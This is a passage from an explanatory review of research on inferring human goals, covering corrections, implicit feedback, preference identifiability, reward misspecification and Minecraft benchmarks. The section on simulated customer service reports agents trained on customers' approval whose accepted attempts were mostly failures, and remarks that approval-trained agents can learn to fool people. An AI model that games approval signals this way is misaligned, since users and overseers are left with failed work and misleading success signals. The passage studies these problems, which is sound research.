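The target error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the model's predicted distribution matches the reference distribution around the true target. The path after the correction best predicted what the person wanted, while the moments before it best predicted when they would step in. A model that used both did well on both tasks, including with people whose corrections it had not seen in training, but it was not significantly better than the best single method on either. Wang and Fitzgerald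 have not yet used the learned values to control a robot, so we don't know whether doing so would reduce how often people have to correct it.

### Follow-up messages to a language model

People also correct language-model assistants, usually by sending another message. It is hard to list every message a person might have sent instead, so a choice set is difficult to write down. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, get around this by letting the model interpret the message itself:

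1. The model reads the conversation so far, $x$, and writes a reply, $y$.
2. The person sends a follow-up, $o$.
3. The training program shows the same model the conversation again with the follow-up added as a hint, and recalculates how likely each word of the original reply would have been.
4. Training makes a word more likely if the hint raised its probability, and less likely if the hint lowered it.

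The training signal for the $i$-th word (strictly a *token*, which may be only part of a word) is

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability for the word and $y_{<i}$ is the reply up to that point. If the hint cuts a word's probability from 20% to 5%, the signal is $\log 0.25 \approx -1.39$. Suppose someone asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. The hint makes the extra words less likely, so training discourages them. If the person changes the subject instead, the probabilities hardly move and the model learns almost nothing.

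Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, on 14,000 real conversations in which people had shown signs of dissatisfaction or asked for changes. They also trained it on 14,000 conversations picked at random:

| Benchmark | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General replies (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
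| Mathematics and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, but they came from real conversations in which nobody labelled replies as good or bad. Selecting which conversations to use clearly helped. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on general replies but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding, which suggests that a model has to interpret complaints well to benefit from them.

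The same training can adapt a model to one person. In tests with simulated users, a language model preferred the adapted model's replies more than 85% of the time after only 50 exchanges. The same language model also played the users, so real people may prefer those replies less often. The method also can't distinguish a sincere correction from an attempt to teach the model bad habits.

Kleine Buening and colleagues could not use about 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 conversations in the selected collection because these had no follow-up. A person may leave without replying because the answer was perfect or because it was hopeless.

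### Silence

Companies can also record whether people copy, like or share a reply. This costs the person no extra effort, but most people who like a reply do none of these things. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, a different group from the robot researchers above, assume that a person copies a reply only if they like it and are also inclined to act. If $p$ is the probability that they like the reply and $t$ is the probability that they act, then

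$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{p(1 - t)}{1 - pt}$$

The value of $t$ depends on the kind of reply. People often copy a useful fact into a document but rarely copy casual conversation. With some invented numbers:

| | Factual answer | Casual conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the person likes the reply, $p$ | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Probability that they act, $t$ | 0.90 | 0.05 |
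| Probability that they copy it | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Probability that they liked it, given that they did not copy it | 0.13 | 0.59 |

Silence after the factual answer is strong evidence that the answer was bad, but silence after the casual reply barely changes the 60% probability that the person liked it. A reward model that counts every uncopied reply as a failure would therefore wrongly learn that people dislike conversation.

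Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, estimates $p$ and $t$ together. It uses its current estimates to calculate the probability that the person liked each uncopied reply, then uses those probabilities to improve the estimates. They measured the results with R², which is 1 when a reward model predicts people's judgements perfectly. Compared with counting silence as disapproval, ImplicitRM raised R² from 0.12 to 0.31, from 0.15 to 0.52 and from 0.55 to 0.79 on three datasets. The best existing methods, which also don't count silence as disapproval, reached 0.28, 0.48 and 0.75, so they already achieved most of the improvement.

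Wang and colleagues needed to know the right answers, so they started from datasets of explicit ratings and simulated who would copy what. Real data are harder to interpret because copying reveals only the product of $p$ and $t$. If people copy 3% of a certain kind of reply, that could mean that 60% like them and 5% of those people copy them, or that 5% like them and 60% of those people copy them. The method needs some further regularity in the data to tell these apart. It also assumes that a copy always means approval, which isn't true of accidental clicks.

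### Politeness

When people do react, they are often kind about failures. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested what this does to a model that learns from its users for weeks. A very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, did 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as good. Across all the experiments, Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulated working lives, some of them lasting a year. The scores below are out of 100 on shopping tasks kept out of training, and come from separate experiments with four or five completed runs each:

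| What decided which attempts to learn from | Score after 14 days |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 62–63 on average |
| The model's own judgement | 27 on average |
| A separate model that often took thanks for approval | 55 and 57 in two runs, 0–3 in three |
| A separate model that waited for a clear verdict | 53–60 in four runs, 0 in one |
| No learning | 14 on average |

The three runs that collapsed in the third row went wrong on the first night. In one, a shopper asked for a pair of loafers and the model bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave the attempt full marks. The first night had so few lessons that one to three attempts like this taught the model to stop buying things. Of the 20 runs that learned from shoppers' reactions, seven included a failed attempt in the first night's training, and six of those ended at 0–3.

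Kongsilp then built a judge that first checks whether the person has given a clear verdict on the result. If they haven't, the model learns nothing from that attempt. On recorded reactions, the judge misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. But clear approval is rare, so the model learned from about two attempts a day, compared with about twenty in the runs that used the true outcome. By day 60, the four runs that had done well had fallen to 9–22, even though at most a tenth of the attempts they learned from were failures. Kongsilp could not explain the decline.

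These results come from simulated shoppers, and the model mostly learned to complete purchases, not to choose better products. Kongsilp also wrote the new judge's guidelines after seeing the loafers failure and included a nearly identical thank-you message as an example, which partly explains the judge's success with such messages in the same shop. The evidence for the collapse is therefore stronger than the evidence that the new judge fixes it.

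### Results the person cannot check

People's reactions can mislead an agent, even when it reads them correctly, if those people don't know what happened. Kongsilp also had models handle simulated customer service for airlines and shops, where the customer sees the conversation but not the company's database. Customers often thanked the agent sincerely after it had used the wrong payment method or missed a detail. Because the judge correctly recognised their gratitude, 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. A larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 23% of its test tasks at the start but only 4% after 30 days.

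Some of that fall may have had other causes. Models that learned only from true successes also got worse overall, from 23% to 13%. With three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be chance. The contrast is clearer on the airline tasks, where the model completed 35% after training on true successes and 2% after training on customers' reactions.

The customers in this experiment lacked the information to object. The agents had not learned to fool anyone, although an agent trained on approval can learn to do that too. Kongsilp suggests watching what people do later, since a returned item or a cancelled booking can expose a failure the customer missed at the time. Nobody has yet tested whether a model can learn from such delayed signals for months without getting worse.

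## What must be assumed about people, and how much do wrong assumptions cost?

In the kitchen example, one step to the left raised the agent's belief in tea from 0.5 to 0.88. The agent could learn that much from a single step only because it took five things for granted:

1. The person's goal is on the agent's list. Bayes' rule only shares out belief among the listed goals. If the person is walking to a drawer of painkillers beside the kettle, two steps left still bring the belief in tea to 0.98.
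2. The human model is right. This is what turns an action into evidence. If the person paces up and down while thinking, an agent that treats every step as progress towards something will draw conclusions from nothing.
3. The agent knows what the person knows. Suppose somebody swapped the kettle and the soup pot overnight and only the agent has noticed. The person heads left for tea, and the agent becomes 88% sure that they want soup.
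4. The goal stays the same, which lets the agent add up evidence from several steps. If the person takes two steps towards the kettle, decides on soup and turns back, the agent still counts the first two steps, although they no longer matter.
5. The person behaves as they would without the agent. Someone who has noticed that the robot always fills the kettle may stop going near it and still want tea.

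The agent gets no warning when one of these assumptions fails. It is as confident in its inference about the person who wants painkillers as it would be about a real tea drinker. The human model is especially hard to check because nobody can observe a person's goal separately and compare it with the inferred goal.

### Any goal can explain any behaviour

An agent might hope to watch someone for long enough to learn their habits and their goal together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that watching alone can never achieve this. They divide behaviour into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and blunders, and the person's policy is

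$$\pi = p(R)$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the agent knows $\pi$, which is what the person would do in every possible situation, so more observation could not help. From $\pi$ alone, the agent has to work out both what the person wants and how the person chooses actions based on those wants.

Without assumptions about how a person's behaviour follows from what they want, any reward function $R$ fits their behaviour $\pi$. We can always choose a planner $p$, which maps reward functions to behaviour, that ignores its input and produces $\pi$, so $p(R) = \pi$. For example, someone who makes tea every morning may love tea, or may hate it and be unable to stop. If an agent makes no further assumptions, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

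A kettle with two states, empty and full, is enough to show the problem. The person fills the kettle when it is empty and switches it on when it is full. They then make tea, which empties it again. Switching on an empty kettle or filling a full one changes nothing. Here are five explanations of this behaviour:

| Planner | Fill when empty | Switch on when empty | Fill when full | Switch on when full |
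|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead for the highest total reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Indifferent: does the same whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Plans ahead for the lowest total reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The top row is the explanation most people would give, that the person wants hot water and knows how to get it. The next three are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, which anyone can construct for any behaviour. The last row is the sensible explanation with both parts reversed.

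All five predict the same actions forever, but they call for different help. If the person wants hot water, the robot should have the kettle ready. If they are indifferent, nothing the robot does matters. A greedy person enjoys filling the kettle for its own sake, so a robot that filled it first would take away half of their enjoyment. In the remaining two cases, the robot should hide the kettle.

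### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has three steps:

1. Every explanation that fits contains the person's policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces it. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy.
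2. A degenerate pair needs only that description and a few extra lines, such as "reward whatever the policy does" and "pick the highest reward". The degenerate pairs are therefore always among the shortest explanations.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a couple of minus signs, so a sensible explanation and its opposite are about equally long.

A common way to favour simplicity is to halve an explanation's prior probability for each extra bit in its program. If the sensible explanation is ten bits longer than a degenerate one, it starts out 1,024 times less probable, and observations cannot change that ratio because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

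The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore claim the result only for languages that, like ordinary ones, express basic operations briefly. Counting running time as well as length still doesn't favor the sensible explanation.

They prove that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest explanations, but only conjecture that the sensible one is more complicated. In the kettle example it is no more complicated, since every row of the table takes a few lines. For a real person, though, a sensible explanation has to include how strong each bias is and where it applies. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This need for detail makes the conjecture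 plausible. Even if the explanations were equally simple, the agent couldn't tell what the person wants from what they want to avoid.

### What shared assumptions can settle

People still judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* that they did not get from observation alone. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour.

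A few everyday assumptions solve the kettle problem. People care about something, which rules out the indifferent planner. They rarely fill kettles for its own sake, which rules out the greedy planner. They also tend to get what they want more often than the opposite, which rules out the two reversed explanations. The Boltzmann-rational formula is also a normative assumption, because it treats better actions as more likely. Agents that use it avoid the impossibility result, but only by assuming something that their data cannot confirm.

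Such assumptions help much less when both explanations are sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards would beat. Bob has been playing very confidently, but Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds those cards. Alice is behaving reasonably in both cases, but her reward functions are exact opposites.

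More observation would help here, because Alice would act differently if she knew Bob's cards. But to use that observation, we must assume that she has the same motive and plays competently in both games. Looking inside her head would also help, if we knew what each part of her thinking referred to.

An agent could ask Alice what she wants, but it would have to interpret her answer just as it interprets her other actions. People's judgements about their own values can change with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a comparison in which American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Shared assumptions can easily rule out absurd explanations, but an assistive agent will therefore often still have to choose between two ordinary ones.

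### Ambiguity that does no harm

An agent does not have to resolve every ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for which ones matter. If several reward functions fit the data equally well, however much data there is, the ambiguity is harmless when they all imply the same answer to what the agent needs to know, such as which policy is best.

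Some reward functions that look completely different pass this test. Let the discount factor $\gamma$ be 0.9, so that a reward one step later counts for 90% as much:

| Action | Simple rewards | Adjusted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Fill when empty | 0 | 90 |
| Switch on when empty | 0 | 0 |
| Fill when full | 0 | −10 |
| Switch on when full | 1 | −99 |

The adjusted rewards seem to describe someone who loves filling kettles and dreads boiling them. But filling the kettle and then switching it on is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ with the simple rewards and $90 - 0.9 \times 99 = 0.9$ with the adjusted ones. The adjustment pays the person when the kettle becomes full and takes the payment back later. Its general form, called *potential shaping*, is

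$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\Phi$ gives each state any number we like. Here $\Phi$ is 100 for a full kettle and 0 for an empty one.

A Boltzmann-rational person behaves identically under both sets of rewards, so an agent cannot tell which set the person has, however long it watches. This is harmless in the original kitchen, because both sets rank every policy in the same order.

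The other ambiguity in a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour is more dangerous. Suppose the kettle is faulty and boils only half the time. The person's decision to switch it on depends on the average reward. An average of 0.5 could mean +1 when it boils and 0 when it doesn't, or −1 when it boils and +2 when it doesn't. The agent can safely confuse the two while the kettle is faulty. Once somebody repairs it, the agent should switch it on if the first is correct and leave it alone if the second is.

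Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If an agent learns rewards of this kind in one environment and uses them in another, the behaviour it saw places essentially no limit on the rewards for actions whose effects have changed. The result assumes that the reward can depend on the action's outcome, as it does with the faulty kettle. The agent could resolve the ambiguity by also watching the person use a working kettle.

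An agent can learn less about what someone wants from perfect behaviour than from imperfect behaviour. If someone always chooses tea over soup and toast, the agent can't tell which of the other two they prefer, and it needs to know if it can't provide tea. Perfectly consistent comparisons show that the person prefers tea to soup and soup to toast, but not by how much. The agent therefore can't decide between guaranteed soup and a gamble that gives either tea or toast.

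If people made Boltzmann-type mistakes, those mistakes would reveal the size of the gaps in value between options, as they do in the Bradley-Terry model. Skalse and colleagues point out that this advantage depends heavily on the mistakes having exactly that form and on the agent having unlimited data.

### When the human model is slightly wrong

Calling the ambiguities above harmless assumes that the human model is exactly right, which it never is. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified which errors the standard models can tolerate. A model that assumes perfect behaviour tolerates none. But with the Boltzmann model, an agent that only needs to know which policies are best gets the right answer for anyone who tries every action occasionally and picks the best actions most often.

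If the agent needs the full ranking of policies, the only error the Boltzmann model tolerates is a wrong value of $\beta$. When the agent has unlimited data and can infer rewards of any size, a wrong $\beta$ makes all the differences between rewards too large or too small by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. The value of $\beta$ made such a difference to the kitchen figures because the agent there had fixed rewards and only a few footsteps to go on.

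A wrong discount factor is far more dangerous. Suppose the agent assumes a discount factor of 0.90 and settles on the adjusted rewards, which fit the person's behaviour perfectly, but the true factor is 0.91. With the learned rewards and the true factor, filling the kettle and boiling it is worth $90 - 0.91 \times 99 = -0.09$. Leaving the kettle empty is worth 0, so an agent using these values will conclude that the person is better off without hot water.

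Making the two discount factors closer doesn't remove the danger, because a larger $\Phi$ can always make up for a smaller difference. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves this for any model that ignores potential shaping, which includes all the standard ones. The paper uses a distance between reward functions that is 0 when the two rank all policies identically and 1 when the rankings are opposite. However small the error in the discount factor, the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. The same holds for errors about how actions change the world. Estimates of how people discount the future vary considerably, so real agents are likely to get the discount factor wrong.

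They also prove that the Boltzmann model can fail when the observed behaviour differs very slightly from what the model predicts. Suppose two options differ in value by 0.01. With $\beta = 1$, the person picks the better one 50.25% of the time, so a tiny error can make the agent infer the opposite preference. Their distance measure counts this as a complete reversal, but the person loses very little because they barely care which option they get. The kettle example is more worrying because the person clearly wants tea and would never get any.

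### Conditions that keep the error small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although their first result is also negative. For any human model and any recorded set of continuous actions, such as exact walking speeds, they can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour nearly matches the model's predictions but whose goal the agent gets badly wrong. This person differs from the model only at the exact actions in the recording. Real people are unlikely to differ from it in this way, so Hong and colleagues looked for conditions that rule such cases out.

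Their main condition, called strong log-concavity, concerns how choices change as a goal parameter changes. Roughly, if making tea more valuable has made an action less likely, making tea more valuable still must not make that action popular again. They also assume that the data single out one goal. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

$\tilde\theta$ is the inferred goal and $\theta^*$ is the true one. $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions for the true goal, and $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving $D$ through better modelling also halves the upper bound on the squared error.

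For a wrong discount factor, they show that

$$D \le \frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1 - \tilde\gamma)(1 - \gamma^*)}\,\lvert \tilde\gamma - \gamma^* \rvert$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\tilde\gamma$ and $\gamma^*$ are the assumed and true discount factors. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the limit is about 4.4. That is very loose. A model could give only a 2% probability to something the person always does and still satisfy it. The bound shows that better models help, but not that a particular model is good enough.

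Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging than the bound, because small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred goal in both settings. In three small grid worlds, simulated people chose between a nearby reward of 1 and a more distant one of unknown size. Some underestimated how often their moves would go astray, and others focused too much on the near future. In a spacecraft-landing game, the agent had to infer the landing pad's location from the behavior of simulated pilots who misjudged the engines or were still learning.

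Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing the landing game. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings and used it as the true human behaviour. The error in the inferred landing site fell as they moved the agent's model from near-perfect play towards this policy.

Skalse and Abate object that real data rarely single out one reward function, and that the log-concavity condition is largely unexamined. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it. The two sets of results are compatible because they give the agent very different amounts of freedom. In each of Hong and colleagues' tests, the agent had to find only one number. In the kettle example, an agent that knows the person wants only hot water, and has to learn only how much, cannot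 arrive at the adjusted rewards, so a small error in the discount factor does no harm. The disaster can happen only if the agent is free to assign any reward to every action.

Restricting the candidate goals therefore protects the agent from small errors in its model of the human, but also makes it more likely that the true goal is excluded.

### People who don't look far ahead

Large, systematic errors are a more common problem than tiny adversarial ones. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases in randomly generated planning problems and a driving simulation. They compared an agent that knew which bias a person had with one that always assumed Boltzmann-rationality. Some biases made the goal harder to infer and others made it easier, but these differences were much smaller than the damage from using the wrong model of the person.

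In one example, a person can go to a reward at the top of a grid or one at the bottom. The person looks at most four steps ahead and can see only the bottom reward, so they go there. The agent mistakes this short sight for a preference and concludes that the bottom reward is not much worse than the top one, because a Boltzmann-rational person would go there only if that were true. The Boltzmann model allows for people who usually pick the best action, but this person reliably picks the worse reward.

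### Learning the biases from data

Because assuming the wrong bias can be so harmful, the agent could instead try to learn how people plan. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. An agent that attributes the same behaviour to a weakness for short-term pleasure might decide that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

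Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies here too, so Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also needed either some tasks where the agent already knows the person's reward function, or the assumption that the person is close to optimal. They represented the planner with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy, and tried two methods:

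- With some known rewards, the network first learned to imitate the person on those tasks. The agent then kept the network fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained the person's behaviour on the other tasks.
- With no known rewards, the network first learned to plan optimally from simulated examples. The agent then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

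The tests used 8,000 demonstrations in random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. The simulated people included an optimal planner, a short-sighted one, two who gave in to or planned around temptation, and two who were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each also had a noisy version that sometimes chose worse actions. The scores below are percentages of the best possible reward that an agent would earn by acting on the inferred rewards, averaged over each group:

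| How the agent modelled the person | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes the person is optimal | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network, assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network, learned with some known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network, learned from an optimal starting point | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Network, learned without that starting point | 3 | 3 | 3 |
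| Exact planning, no learned biases | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming either standard model. Without the extra assumption of an optimal starting point, however, the network inferred rewards that were almost worthless, even though it predicted people's actions on new maps at least as well as the others. For the optimal planner, its predictions were right 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the version with the starting point. As Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would lead us to expect, predicting actions well did not mean that the agent had understood what the person wanted.

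Shah and colleagues are cautious about the successful versions. They judge that the loss from neural networks' approximate planning outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. For an optimal planner without noise, exact planning recovered 98% of the possible reward, while the network trained with known rewards recovered 87%. The table suggests a more mixed picture, since exact planning did very badly with noisy people, recovering 9% for the noisy version of the optimal planner.

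All the people in these tests were simulated, and the assumption that someone plans the same way across tasks is strong. Someone overconfident about deadlines may be realistic about cooking. Shah and colleagues recommend a compromise in which the agent starts with what psychologists already know about human biases and learns the rest. The human model with limited planning, which was used to recognise the forgotten key, is one example.

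## What if the goal cannot be listed in advance, or has not yet been formed?

A short list of candidate goals protects an agent from small errors in its model of the human, but many everyday goals cannot be listed in advance. For example, a beautiful waterfall or a well-salted soup is easier to recognise than to define. The MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 tested whether agents could learn such goals.

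### Waterfalls, caves and village houses

Shah and colleagues described four tasks in the video game Minecraft, each in a paragraph of English, without a reward function. The tasks were to find a cave, build a waterfall and photograph it, pen two animals beside a village house, and build a new house in the style of the village. To take the photograph, the agent moved to a good viewpoint and ended the game, and its last view counted as the picture.

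They chose Minecraft because many simpler games reveal the goal. In some Atari games, an agent that does the wrong thing dies or gets stuck, so even an agent driven only by curiosity scores well. Minecraft players pursue all sorts of projects, and nothing in the game favours making a waterfall over any of the others.

Competitors received recordings of people doing the tasks and could use any method. Human judges then watched videos of two agents and chose the one that had done better. The organisers turned these choices into scores centred near 0, which rank the players within one contest but can't be compared between years.

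*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports three winners with very close scores. KAIROS (0.67) combined hand-written scripts with an image classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled pictures. Obsidian (0.61) relied entirely on imitating the recordings. NotYourRL (0.55) also imitated them, after abandoning a reward model.

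For that reward model, the team had no time to collect people's judgements, so it generated comparisons by rule, preferring clips of a person to clips of the agent and later clips to earlier ones. The reward model picked the preferred clip more than 80% of the time, but training the agent with it brought no visible improvement. Such comparisons can teach a model to tell people from agents without teaching it what makes a waterfall beautiful.

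In 2022, competitors could start from a model that already knew how to move around and explore. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, also had two human experts play, which gives the scores a reference point:

| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better human expert | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
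| Other human expert | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Organisers' imitation baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

GoUp trained detectors to find caves, animals and flat ground, then ran scripts that built pillars, walls and doors. UniTeam searched the recordings for the moment most like the present one and copied what the person did next. KAIROS returned with a method much closer to RLHF, combining imitation with a reward model trained on people's comparisons. It won a research prize but scored slightly below the baseline.

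The winning programmers' scripts fixed what a house consists of, so the programmers had written part of the goal themselves. This worked better than anything the other teams' agents learned, but human players still did much better.

### What one score leaves out

Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) turned the competition into a lasting benchmark, *BEDD*. They released nearly 14,000 videos (about 361 hours) of people doing the tasks and 3,049 comparisons by 65 judges. The judges also answered more specific questions, such as which player chose a better location or seemed more human.

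These answers show where an agent fails. GoUp created waterfalls almost as reliably as the human experts, but did worse at choosing a location and taking a good photograph. A test that only checked for falling water would have missed this. In the cave task, GoUp searched in sensible places but often failed to find a cave, which suggests its cave detector was the weak point. No trained agent beat the human experts on any of the questions.

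### Newer agents in Minecraft

Agents have improved since then. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, present a system called Mirror that has no reward function and never sees which keys a person pressed. It works in a loop:

1. A video model looks at the game so far and generates the next moments of a video in which an expert does the task.
2. A second model guesses which key presses and mouse movements would produce that video. The agent tries them, with some random variation.
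3. The agent records what its actions actually did, and the second model learns from the result. A failed attempt is still a correct example of what those keys do.

Ryu and colleagues trained the video model on 2,946 hours of Minecraft videos and then on the BASALT recordings. After five hours of play, Mirror had the highest success rate on the cave and waterfall tasks. Across the benchmark, it beat every method that did not rely on hand-written rules. The researchers believe it is the first system to complete the waterfall task using only learned behaviour.

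These results are success rates, but the benchmark's rules call for people to compare the videos. They show that Mirror can make a waterfall and end the episode, but not how its photographs compare with a person's. Mirror also depends on a video model that already captures what expert play looks like. Mirror learns what the recorded players generally did, which is enough for a contest but may not suit someone with unusual taste.

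Length and difficulty are no longer the main obstacles in Minecraft. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents that were told to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. They won after 27 hours, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. The agents acted by writing code and reading text, which is easier in some ways than playing from the screen. The game could also check whether they had reached their goal, because the server recorded the victory. It could not check whether an agent had built a beautiful waterfall.

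### Goals written as sentences

The BASALT organisers at least knew which four tasks they wanted done, but a shopper may add requirements during a conversation, first asking for "ingredients for a cake", then saying that it must serve 12, ruling out dairy and requesting a particular brand. In *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) extend the assistance game to cover such conversations. They later expanded the paper under the title *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*.

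The ordinary assistance game draws one goal $\theta$ from a fixed set. Here the person has a set of goals $G_t$ at each time $t$, and goals can join or leave it. Each goal is a sentence, such as "no dairy". The reward is the number of current goals that the state of the world satisfies:

$$r(s_t, G_t) = \sum_{g \in G_t} \mathbf{1}[s_t \text{ satisfies } g]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. An agent cannot apply Bayes' rule to every possible sentence, so Ma and colleagues built an approximate method called GOOD, short for "GOals from Open-ended Dialogue". They make no claim that it finds the best action or settles on the right goals. It works as follows:

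1. The agent starts with one placeholder, which stands for any goal it hasn't thought of.
2. It talks to the person. A language model reads the conversation and proposes several lists of up to eight goals. Some of these goals are guesses about things the person hasn't mentioned.
3. A language model removes lists that have become irrelevant, unsafe or repetitive.
4. For a sample of pairs, a language model judges which of the two lists better represents what this person wants. Ma and colleagues describe this as simulating people with different intents.
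5. The agent turns each list's wins and losses into a score. It acts on lists with high scores and asks about the others.

A win or a loss counts for two points, and a tie gives both lists one point, as a win if both seem likely and as a loss if neither does. The estimated probability that a list wins is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}, \qquad \alpha = \text{win points} + 1, \quad \beta = \text{loss points} + 1$$

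This $\beta$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the Boltzmann formula. A list that wins three comparisons and loses none scores $7/8$, or 87.5%. That exceeds the 85% threshold that Ma and colleagues used, and the estimate's variance is low enough to pass a second test. One loss would lower the score to $7/10$, so the agent would ask more questions before acting.

These scores don't add up to 1, so they are not a belief in the usual sense. "Lemon cake" and "cake without nuts" can reasonably both score 90%, because the person may want both. A simpler version of GOOD skips the comparisons and has a language model pick the most likely list.

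Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and programming. A language model played the people, following written profiles. One was a busy marketing manager who was allergic to nuts and loved lemon drizzle cake. In every domain, at least one version of GOOD did as well as or better than agents without goal lists, at a slightly higher cost per round. Language models gave most of the scores, but people also rated some of the shopping carts and robot actions:

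| Agent | People's rating | Language model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping, conversation only | 65% | 76% |
| Shopping, GOOD with direct choice | 77% | 84% |
| Shopping, GOOD with comparisons | 75% | 82% |
| Robot, conversation only | 44% | 29% |
| Robot, GOOD with direct choice | 62% | 48% |
| Robot, GOOD with comparisons | 63% | 76% |

People clearly preferred the agents that kept goal lists, but saw almost no difference between the two ways of ranking the goals. The language model rated the two ways very differently in the robot tests. Ma and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between the human and language model ratings in those tests, but they calculated it from only three pairs of averages. The human ratings are therefore good evidence for keeping a list of goals, while the language model's ratings are weak evidence for any particular way of ranking it.

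### When nobody proposes the true goal

Ranking is useful only if the right goal is among the candidates. Ma and colleagues tested this separately with 30 multiple-choice questions, where the right answer stood in for the person's goal. In one version, the 20 candidates always included the right answer. In the other, a language model wrote ten candidates of its own:

| Method | Right answer always included | Model writes the candidates |
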